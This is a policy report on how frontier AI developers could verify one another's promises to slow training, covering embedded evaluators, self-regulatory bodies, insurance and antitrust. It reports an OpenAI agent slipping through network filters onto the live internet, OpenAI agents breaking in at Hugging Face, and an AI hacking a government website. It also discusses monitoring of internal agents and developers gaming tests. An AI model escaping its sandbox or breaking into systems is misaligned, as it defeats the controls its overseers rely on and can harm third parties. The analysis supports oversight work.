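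Broad access is much better for verifying restraint. The engineers who exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom had not come to look for them, but saw them because they were there every day. An evaluator who can look around a company's systems might similarly come across a training run that nobody had mentioned, which an evaluator limited to an approved project would probably miss. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, for example, but it would need to see how OpenAI was using the rest of its chips to confirm that there was no larger run.

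Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since every outsider is another possible route for a leak. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several frontier companies would be an attractive target.

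#### What the evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Like INPO's promise of confidentiality, this rule could encourage employees to talk. But if an employee told Apollo about a forbidden training run, Apollo would need other evidence or OpenAI's confirmation before it could tell the public.

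Transluce's agreement has a larger gap. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even though other outsiders can hardly observe how OpenAI uses them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives OpenAI's directors an independent view of the company without informing its rivals.

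The right to report a refusal is still valuable. Suppose an evaluator asks for a record of how a company has used its chips during a pause, and the company declines. If the evaluator can't publish the refusal, competitors may wrongly assume that somebody has checked. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI turned down.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September. He noted that OpenAI presented it as meeting a weaker promise made later at the White House, without mentioning the original one. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down a takeover offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests that it values its independence, but its main audience is still the company it is examining.

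### How fast is Anthropic moving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best indication so far of what an evaluator with deep access can tell the outside world. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

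The estimate matters for restraint because Amodei had called for slower progress in September. It also affects how much a company could gain by cheating, because a developer that doubles its pace can gain as much from three months of secret work as it once gained from six. A rival then has half as long to discover the breach before it does the same damage.

#### What Anthropic had told the public

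METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

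METR calculated from the confidential figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was accurate for that indicator, but an outsider with only the public version could not have known how close to two the factor was.

The episode also shows how much the wording of an agreement to slow down would matter. If companies agreed not to exceed twice their old rate of progress, a company moving at 1.97 times its old rate could declare that it was complying. A rival would want to know that number and how uncertain it was.

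#### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

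In METR's exercise with four companies earlier in the year, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise in its report. The difference is probably due to the subject, since in the spring METR was mainly assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, and in the autumn it was studying how Anthropic made progress. Competitors can learn more from evidence about how a company makes progress, so the company has more reason to hide it.

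That is awkward for mutual restraint, because the competitors who most want the evidence are the people Anthropic most wants to keep it from. But whether a company has kept a promise not to start a particular training run could be easier to report on than its rate of progress, because an evaluator could confirm that no such run had begun without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Judging a rate of progress takes more interpretation. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

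Suppose several companies promised to stay below 1.5 times their old rate of progress, and an evaluator estimated that one of them had reached 1.7, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 2.1. The company could deny breaking the promise, and if it had redacted most of the evidence, its rivals could not judge who was right. A breach of a limit on the computing power used for training would be much harder to dispute.

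### Can an evaluator check a company that invited it?

Critics doubt that an evaluator can restrain a company that controls the evaluator's access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

The concern about independence is partly social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The AI safety community is small, so this problem would be hard to avoid without losing much of the available expertise.

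METR's record suggests that these ties have not made it timid. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticised the sample size, the questions and their framing. METR also reported weaknesses in the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October.

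METR also has less financial reason to please Anthropic than the Gujarat auditors had to please the factories that hired them. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it needs companies' permission to do its work, and an evaluator that offends a company might lose access.

Staffing is a more serious weakness. Anthropic had around 5,500 employees on LinkedIn in the summer of 2026, judging by the count of petition signatures, or about 900 for each of METR's six evaluators. INPO brings 18 to 25 experts to a full review of a single nuclear plant. METR's team can stay much longer than INPO's visitors and can use AI to search records, but six people can't watch everything a company of this size does.

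Outside evaluators would also have to deal with deliberate concealment. After an early review of an Anthropic risk report, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process. Employee-like access should help, because evaluators can check more of what the company tells them. But nobody appears to have tested whether an embedded team would find a training run that a company had tried to hide.

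Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI's four assessors mostly cover different subjects, so they will not routinely check one another's results, whereas Gujarat's auditors faced random re-checks. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help it compare the two, but it has different access at each.

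Gyges is right that METR has no lasting authority over Anthropic. The company invited METR in, and no law requires it to let METR stay. METR can publish a critical report, and Anthropic can disagree with it and carry on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

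Embedded evaluators can still be useful to a rival. Suppose each developer has promised to pause only while the others do. If Anthropic expelled its evaluators halfway through the pause, the other companies could treat the expulsion as a warning and prepare to resume training. But they would need to hear about it quickly, and the evaluators would need the right to announce it.

### A White House pledge without penalties

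At the end of September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to third-party evaluations and to have an independent board committee review internal reports on the company's controls.

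The pledge covers more of the industry than the July petition did. Meta joined, and so did xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, had not endorsed the petition. The companies promised to put controls in place, but the commitments Duball describes do not limit how much anyone can train, so a company could keep all of them while developing more powerful models as fast as it liked.

Board committees would receive the internal reports, and the pledge sets broad requirements for outside assessments. But the White House announced no way to enforce any of it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He argued that the models' complexity makes it very hard for outsiders to examine them. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can examine a good deal if a company gives them access.

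Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the pledge as a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Courts may impose some liability without a new law, and OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A lawsuit can punish a company after an accident, but it does much less to reveal a broken promise to slow down when nobody outside the company has suffered obvious harm.

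The White House pledge has had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI referred to it when they announced their embedded evaluators. But Anthropic had already committed to embedding evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's assessors have narrower access than Altman had promised before he signed the pledge. It may therefore have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

### SAFA and the brokers' regulator

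Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a permanent body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that SAFA would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Li Jia reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

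SAFA would support outside testing of models before companies deploy them, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also clarify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. This could be its most useful task for restraint, because SAFA might turn a vague promise to slow down into a limit that an inspector could measure. Testing a model before release can't reveal whether a company has secretly trained another one.

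#### What FINRA can do

The companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulator. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by fees and other payments from the firms it regulates. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, which makes FINRA very different from an ordinary industry club.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
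|---|---|---|
| Who must belong | Almost every US broker that deals with the public | Undecided |
| Access to information | FINRA can demand documents and testimony, and inspect a member's books | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Government's role | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals | None planned |

FINRA's penalties are powerful because a broker that loses its membership generally cannot stay in business. But if Google left SAFA, it could keep training and selling AI models unless governments, insurers or customers required membership.

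FINRA's powers also depend on the government that oversees it. In a 2024 case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. So even in the industry SAFA would copy, a private body may need to let a public regulator review its harshest penalty before imposing it.

Inspectors with legal powers can still miss wrongdoing in places those powers don't cover. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage while he ran an enormous fraud through the same firm's investment advisory business. A committee that FINRA appointed to review its inspections concluded in 2009 that its examiners had come across facts worth pursuing. But FINRA had no legal authority to inspect the advisory business. An inspector with full access to one part of an AI company could likewise miss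 a training run hidden in another.

#### The argument over self-regulation

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea that AI companies could police themselves. Li describes the worry that established companies could use SAFA to set rules that keep out competitors, especially developers that release their models openly. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suspected that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation mainly to show they are responding to public concern.

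DNA makers' experience partly supports the other side. The IGSC's screening rule came before any federal guidance, and the federal policy of 2026 has much in common with it. SAFA could develop standards and train auditors while Congress is deadlocked, and a later law could make those standards and audits compulsory. But DNA makers waited 17 years for the government to start testing suppliers, and AI companies are unlikely to have that long.

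The founders could still give SAFA a better chance by keeping it separate from any trade association that lobbies for the industry, as the Deepwater Horizon commission advised for offshore oil. SAFA should also avoid letting the same people set the standards and work under them. The candidates for its scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although the planners had not approached everyone on their list. Both have relevant expertise, but SAFA would certify auditors such as METR and set standards for OpenAI.

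The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some of the planners thought it lacked the resources to keep up. Membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face SAFA's first assessments, but could face them later if their models became capable enough. Starting with three companies may be better than waiting for everyone when the goal is safety standards, but in a joint pause the three would still have to worry about what Meta and SpaceX were training.

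## Arguments over which features could transfer to AI developers

Most authors who have asked how AI companies could police one another started by looking at nuclear power. They agree that the companies face a common danger but disagree about what would make a company act on it. Only one of the four main comparisons deals with restraint, and the others are about safety more generally.

### What the comparisons conclude

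Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make the case for industry bodies in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that voluntary schemes improved safety in aviation and nuclear power, and could do the same for AI by using the leading companies' expertise and money without burdening them too heavily. They draw four lessons from each industry and make seven recommendations, five for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators.

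Their choice of cases favours this conclusion. They picked two industries in which such bodies had been key to improving safety, so the comparison can show how voluntary schemes succeed but not how often. The chemical industry's code would have been a less encouraging example. Aviation is also a better model for safety than for restraint, because airlines' voluntary schemes rely heavily on pilots and mechanics reporting their own mistakes, usually without punishment. Self-reporting works for hazards that nobody wants, but a company secretly training a model will not report itself.

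In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj called the largest AI companies "hostages of one another", borrowing a phrase from INPO's founding chairman. He argued that they should regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did, before they lose credibility and suffer legal consequences, though he still considered government regulation essential. As evidence of the danger, he cited an AI that had hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

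The AI companies that Bhardwaj describes as hostages differ from nuclear operators, though. He worries that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others will feel compelled to follow or will take it as permission. A nuclear operator that cut corners at its own plant put little pressure on other operators to do the same. INPO was a response to operators' fear of an accident at another operator's plant, but AI developers also fear falling behind their competitors.

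Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that developers will overcome that fear by themselves. He asks when insurance makes companies safer, given that it also protects them from the cost of their mistakes. He finds that competition already pushes AI developers to reduce small, frequent failures, such as chatbots inventing facts, because customers notice them. But it discourages work on preventing rare catastrophes, which takes time and money and wins few customers. Trout therefore wants a law requiring frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

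#### A pause that a failed test would trigger

The oldest comparison, and the one that deals with restraint, comes from *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). The paper proposed that developers test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, and the other developers would stop work on similar models. They would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

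Alaga and Schuett compared four ways to run this scheme: public pressure alone, a contract among the developers, a shared auditor, and a law. They wanted a law eventually, but thought a shared auditor offered the best balance of benefit and feasibility. Each developer would sign an agreement with the same outside auditor, which would test all their models, warn the other developers when a model failed, and decide when work could restart. At the time, only ARC Evals, which later became METR, seemed able to do this.

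They also saw several ways the scheme could go wrong. A developer could train its models to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor had examined. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their methods during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ended. An auditor could not rule this out by confirming that nobody was training a large model.

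### Would one developer's accident cost its rivals?

Trout bases the case for shared loss on the reaction to nuclear accidents. After Three Mile Island and Fukushima, operators that had played no part in the accident faced a public backlash and stricter regulation. Major nuclear accidents also strengthened campaigns against nuclear power in other countries, such as Germany and Switzerland. Trout thinks AI companies face a similar risk because the public is already pessimistic about AI and business customers find it hard to judge how dangerous a model is.

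Events in 2026 give this some support. The growing demand was for every lab to slow down, but Axios traced it to disclosures by individual companies. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades, and in July OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in.

But an accident might also remove a competitor. After Three Mile Island, households that disliked their utility usually could not switch to another, while many AI customers can switch suppliers easily. Suppose an accident at one AI company leads to new rules that cost each of its three rivals $5 billion, but each rival also gains $6 billion from customers who leave that company. Each rival ends up $1 billion better off. If the accident were bad enough for governments to shut down the whole industry, every company would lose heavily. Shared loss is therefore probably a strong motive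 to prevent the worst accidents and a weak one to prevent moderate ones.

Making companies share the cost of each other's accidents may not be enough to start inspections either. The blogger aashishreddy argues that INPO emerged partly because the retrospective premiums under the Price-Anderson Act gave each operator a strong reason to monitor the others. But Trout points out that Congress added those premiums in 1975, and operators did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the 1979 accident. AI developers might also wait for a disaster, even if a law made them share its cost.

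Shared loss can also give companies a reason to keep quiet. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI companies that depended on a common reputation might likewise want to inspect one another thoroughly but publish as little as possible.

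### Can rivals inspect without taking secrets home?

US nuclear operators could lend staff to INPO partly because they seldom competed for the same customers. But an AI engineer who learned how a rival trained its models while inspecting it might save her own company months of work.

The main argument for using rivals' staff as inspectors anyway is that they know the most. Trout writes that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the industry, and suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to a mutual insurer as nuclear operators lend them to INPO. A rival's engineer would also be hard to fool, since she would know how many chips a given job should need. And researchers already take some secrets with them when they move between labs, which they can do because California does not enforce contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor. But an inspector might see all of a company's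 projects, while a departing researcher mainly knows her own.

AI experts have been lukewarm about having one lab scrutinize another. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which this was among the least popular proposals, with an average score of 0.7 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents from the labs themselves averaged 1.2, compared with 0.3 for those from universities and 0.2 for those from civil society. With so few respondents, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that lab staff were the main opponents, at least before the AI race became as expensive as it is now.

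A neutral inspector would largely avoid leaking secrets to a competitor. The shared auditor in *Coordinated pausing* would also apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone. But one organisation's judgement could cost a developer billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett thought companies might accept this only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were objective enough and their main competitors took part. Even then, they thought companies might refuse. Using several auditors would spread the power and might reveal more kinds of danger, but the auditors would find it harder to agree on what should trigger a pause.

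Neutral inspectors seem better suited than rivals' engineers to checking restraint on site, since rivals need to know only whether a company has kept its promise. Rivals' engineers could help design the inspection from outside and suggest how they would cheat if they were the ones being inspected. This would use their suspicion and much of their expertise without giving them access to a competitor's work.

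### What would give a bad report consequences?

INPO's reports matter partly because the operators' insurer and the NRC can act on them. Inspection reports on AI developers would likewise need an insurer, a court or a regulator able to act on them.

#### Insurers

Insurers have often acted as private regulators. LawAI, a think tank, describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and how property insurers later paid to develop electrical safety standards. After the Second World War, insurers funded crash ratings for cars and lobbied for compulsory airbags. They did this because lower risks let them offer cheaper cover and win more customers. Insurers can also strengthen public rules. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that US state and local governments almost always adopt model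 safety codes because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them, and set prices accordingly.

NEIL, the nuclear insurer that uses INPO's evaluations, is a mutual, meaning that its customers own it. Trout argues that mutuals usually prevent accidents better than insurers with outside shareholders, because their customers benefit when the others are careful and know where to look for problems. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though an insurer with outside shareholders already covered operators' liability.

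As aashishreddy points out, nuclear insurers could study fairly stable reactor designs and learn from earlier incidents, but AI systems change quickly and there is no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion, the minimum he wants the law to require.

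At those prices, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Even if a bad report doubled the premium, the increase would be tiny compared with the value of a few months' lead. Trout himself doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

An insurer would have far more influence if a developer could not legally operate without cover. Trout's proposed law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. It would stop insurers from excluding the worst risks, and stop a company like Google from insuring itself through a subsidiary. If developers failed to set up a mutual, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price. But the threat of losing cover would depend on the law requiring it, so the scheme would be government regulation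 as much as private insurance.

Even this scheme would need changes to enforce a pause. Insurers pay for harm, so a secret training run that hurts nobody would lead to no claim. The policy would have to make cover conditional on the developer keeping its promise to pause. Trout does suggest that ordinary pricing could slow companies down. Insurers that can't tell which developers are more careful can still charge more to those operating on a larger scale, which would discourage companies from expanding too fast.

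#### Courts and regulators

Liability also applies mainly after harm has occurred, and someone has to prove what caused it. Investigators can usually trace radiation back to a reactor. It would be harder to prove that a model's answer led, through several people's actions, to an outbreak of disease, as aashishreddy notes. Trout warns that if courts judge a company by whether it followed normal industry practice, a single insurer covering the whole industry would have a reason to keep that practice undemanding. He prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

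Developers could write penalties into a contract with one another or with an auditor. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a company might choose to break such a contract and pay the penalty, so they suggest linking its size to the company's revenue. They also propose that cloud providers refuse to supply computing power to developers that ignore a pause. That could work against a company that rents its computing power, but not one that owns its data centres.

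This leaves the government. American officials have so far avoided the role that the NRC plays for INPO, as the White House pledge shows. A future government could take a harder line, and Trout cites research suggesting that the constant threat of stricter rules helps sustain self-regulation. But a developer deciding whether to cheat in the next few months might not take that threat very seriously.

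### What happens when some developers stay out?

Some danger remains even if every developer means well. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people can each take a risky step alone and the one who most underestimates the risk is likely to do so. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 14% with three developers and about 40% with ten.

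New companies may be the least willing to join a scheme that would restrain them. Most of the nuclear start-ups that Camacho reported on had not joined INPO. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said such companies are trying to make money and will question anything "not directly contributing" to it, according to Futurism. INPO's experience with established utilities is therefore a poor guide to whether young AI companies would join a similar scheme.

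#### China

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people were too worried that a pause would let China catch up. They expected pauses to be short and US export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. They also thought Chinese companies had less reason to develop frontier language models, because they feared trouble from the Communist Party. That last argument looks weaker now, because Axios reported that by July 2026 American labs and officials were worried that Chinese models were closing the gap.

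A pause can still be worthwhile if the companies outside it are far enough behind. If the nearest outsider is eight months behind and keeps moving at its usual pace, a six-month pause would leave the members two months ahead. Outsiders that usually copy the leaders' methods might slow down a little if they have nothing new to copy. But members would need a reliable estimate of the gap, and should agree in advance how small it could get before they resumed.

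#### Models that anyone can download

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on their own computers. *Coordinated pausing* relies on developers being able to restrict access to a model after discovering that a similar one is dangerous. A company can do this if customers reach the model through its servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted participating developers not to release the weights of frontier models. That condition would probably keep out companies whose business depends on releasing them.

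An open release also lets other people continue a model's training. An inspector could confirm that the original developer had stopped training but know nothing about the hundreds of organisations that might be building on its work. An advantage of openness is that anyone can test how capable a released model is, but those tests don't reveal the next model the company is training in private.

### Why a joint pause could be illegal

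Antitrust law might bar developers from agreeing on a pause, even if all of them wanted to join. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to competition, but they usually condemn a plain agreement among competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering its supposed benefits. Customers who overpaid because of such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

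A joint pause looks like a limit on output, since developers would be agreeing to offer customers less than they could, or to offer it later. If they agree that nobody will release a new model before July, they stop competing on speed. Under a safety standard, such as an agreement to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, each developer can still try to pass the test first and sell the better product. But a standard that no model could meet for a year would have much the same effect as a one-year pause.

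Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, warn that US courts may refuse to excuse an anticompetitive scheme even if it serves the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price to protect public safety.

#### What competitors may tell one another

Exchanging information can cause antitrust trouble even without a formal agreement. Warning a rival about a security flaw is fairly safe. Telling it when the next training run will start, how many chips the run will use or what the finished model will cost is much riskier, because companies can use such details to coordinate. The start date and chip count are also what a rival would most want to know during a pause.

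A neutral inspector could keep the details from competitors and report only whether each company had kept its promise. Alaga and Schuett think that separate agreements with a third party could avoid the antitrust problem altogether. This seems too optimistic, because courts can treat separate contracts as one conspiracy if the companies signed them as part of a common plan. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2015, when it held that Apple had organised book publishers to raise the price of e-books.

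Alaga and Schuett also advise developers to make their commitments independently, to avoid discussing plans to pause, and not to retaliate against companies that stay out. This reduces the legal risk but removes much of what makes mutual restraint work, because each developer wants to promise to pause only if the others do, and to know that a company that refuses will face some penalty.

#### Amodei, Altman and the lawsuit

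In September 2026, Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Altman meant steps OpenAI could take alone, such as matching Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators. A company may need a waiver to agree with its rivals on how much they will all slow down, but it doesn't need one to slow down on its own.

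Both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit by four consumers, who accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since separate decisions to slow down are legal. But the case gives developers a reason not to promise publicly that they will pause if their rivals do, because a court might read a promise meant to reassure rivals as an offer to make an agreement.

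A US waiver would also leave the companies exposed to competition law abroad. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe had nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver.

#### Should they get an exemption?

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies could slow down without anyone's permission (RT's *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (2026)). In *How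 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Sacks is right about the law, but his answer ignores the competitive pressure that made the companies want to act together. The critics' suspicion is still reasonable. A pause would protect the leading companies, because they could keep selling their current models while any challenger that joined had to stop catching up. The leaders could also save billions of dollars on training without losing customers to one another.

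In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The answer probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Existing law leaves a good deal of room for common tests, incident reports and a shared inspector. A joint limit on training is much harder to defend, and consumers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute.

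Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption instead of the broad one the companies wanted. It might let developers agree to limit computing power for a fixed number of months, require a neutral inspector to check the limit, and keep the ban on discussing prices or dividing up customers. Trout's compulsory insurance might also give developers legal protection to cooperate on safety practices, though not necessarily to limit how much they train. Until Congress acts, it is safer for each developer to announce its own delay and let an independent evaluator check it, without negotiating with its rivals over how long they will wait.

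## How inspectors could check a promise to delay training

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their work in autumn 2026 without first making a deal with their rivals. Their promises differed in what they covered and in how easily an inspector could check them.

### What the companies promised

#### Anthropic's delay

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models, so it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

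EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted that the delay applies to pretraining and not to the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Under that wording, Anthropic could still run small experiments and give its existing models more reinforcement learning.

An inspector would have to confirm both that the run had not started and that it would otherwise have started in November. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

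Four days after the essay, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released one. A company with a strong new model may have plenty to do before it starts another, so a gap in training may not be a deliberate delay. The best evidence of a real delay would be plans written before the decision to delay, such as a reservation of chips for November.

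Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to other work, including alignment. An inspector could check this by looking at staff lists and at who was still changing the pretraining code. Confirming the move would show that Anthropic had given something up to delay training, but not what its chips were doing.

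#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei called the promise an experiment and proposed that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

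This promise leaves a lot to interpretation. Developers often train a model in several stages, so they could disagree about when the 14 days begin. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts. For instance, an engineer might use a new model to make Anthropic's software run faster, which would help both safety and capabilities researchers.

An inspector would need the date each model was finished, a log of everyone who used it over the next 14 days, and some way to tell what they used it for. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests running software that reads people's requests to a model and its answers, and flags forbidden research. Many AI companies already use such software to catch other kinds of misuse. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to make the software flag AI research too, but very hard to prove to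 outsiders that it covers everything.

#### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the network's filters, got onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

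In one way this pause would be easier to check than Anthropic's delay, because almost any work with the covered models would have been a breach. But an inspector would need a list of those models and would need to know when the wider pause began. OpenAI itself chose the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

| Promise | What an inspector would need | What the companies had shown outsiders by early December 2026 |
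|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay to January | Earlier plans for a November start, and records of what every large group of chips was doing | Amodei's essay and charts of past models |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each model's finishing date, and logs of who used it and why | The wording of the promise |
| OpenAI's pause | A list of the models covered, the times when jobs stopped and restarted, and the test results | OpenAI's account of the incident, the pause and its conditions |

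No independent body appears to have published a finding on whether either company kept its word. OpenAI did not name its embedded assessors until about eight weeks after the incident. METR's team was already inside Anthropic when the delay began, so it may be able to check that promise while the answer still matters.

### What an inspector could examine

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying an international ban on certain AI research. Competitors can't use some of these, such as search warrants and spying, but many would work for an inspector the company had agreed to admit. Each method has gaps, but using several together makes cheating harder because the company has to keep all the false evidence consistent.

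#### Chips, contracts and electricity

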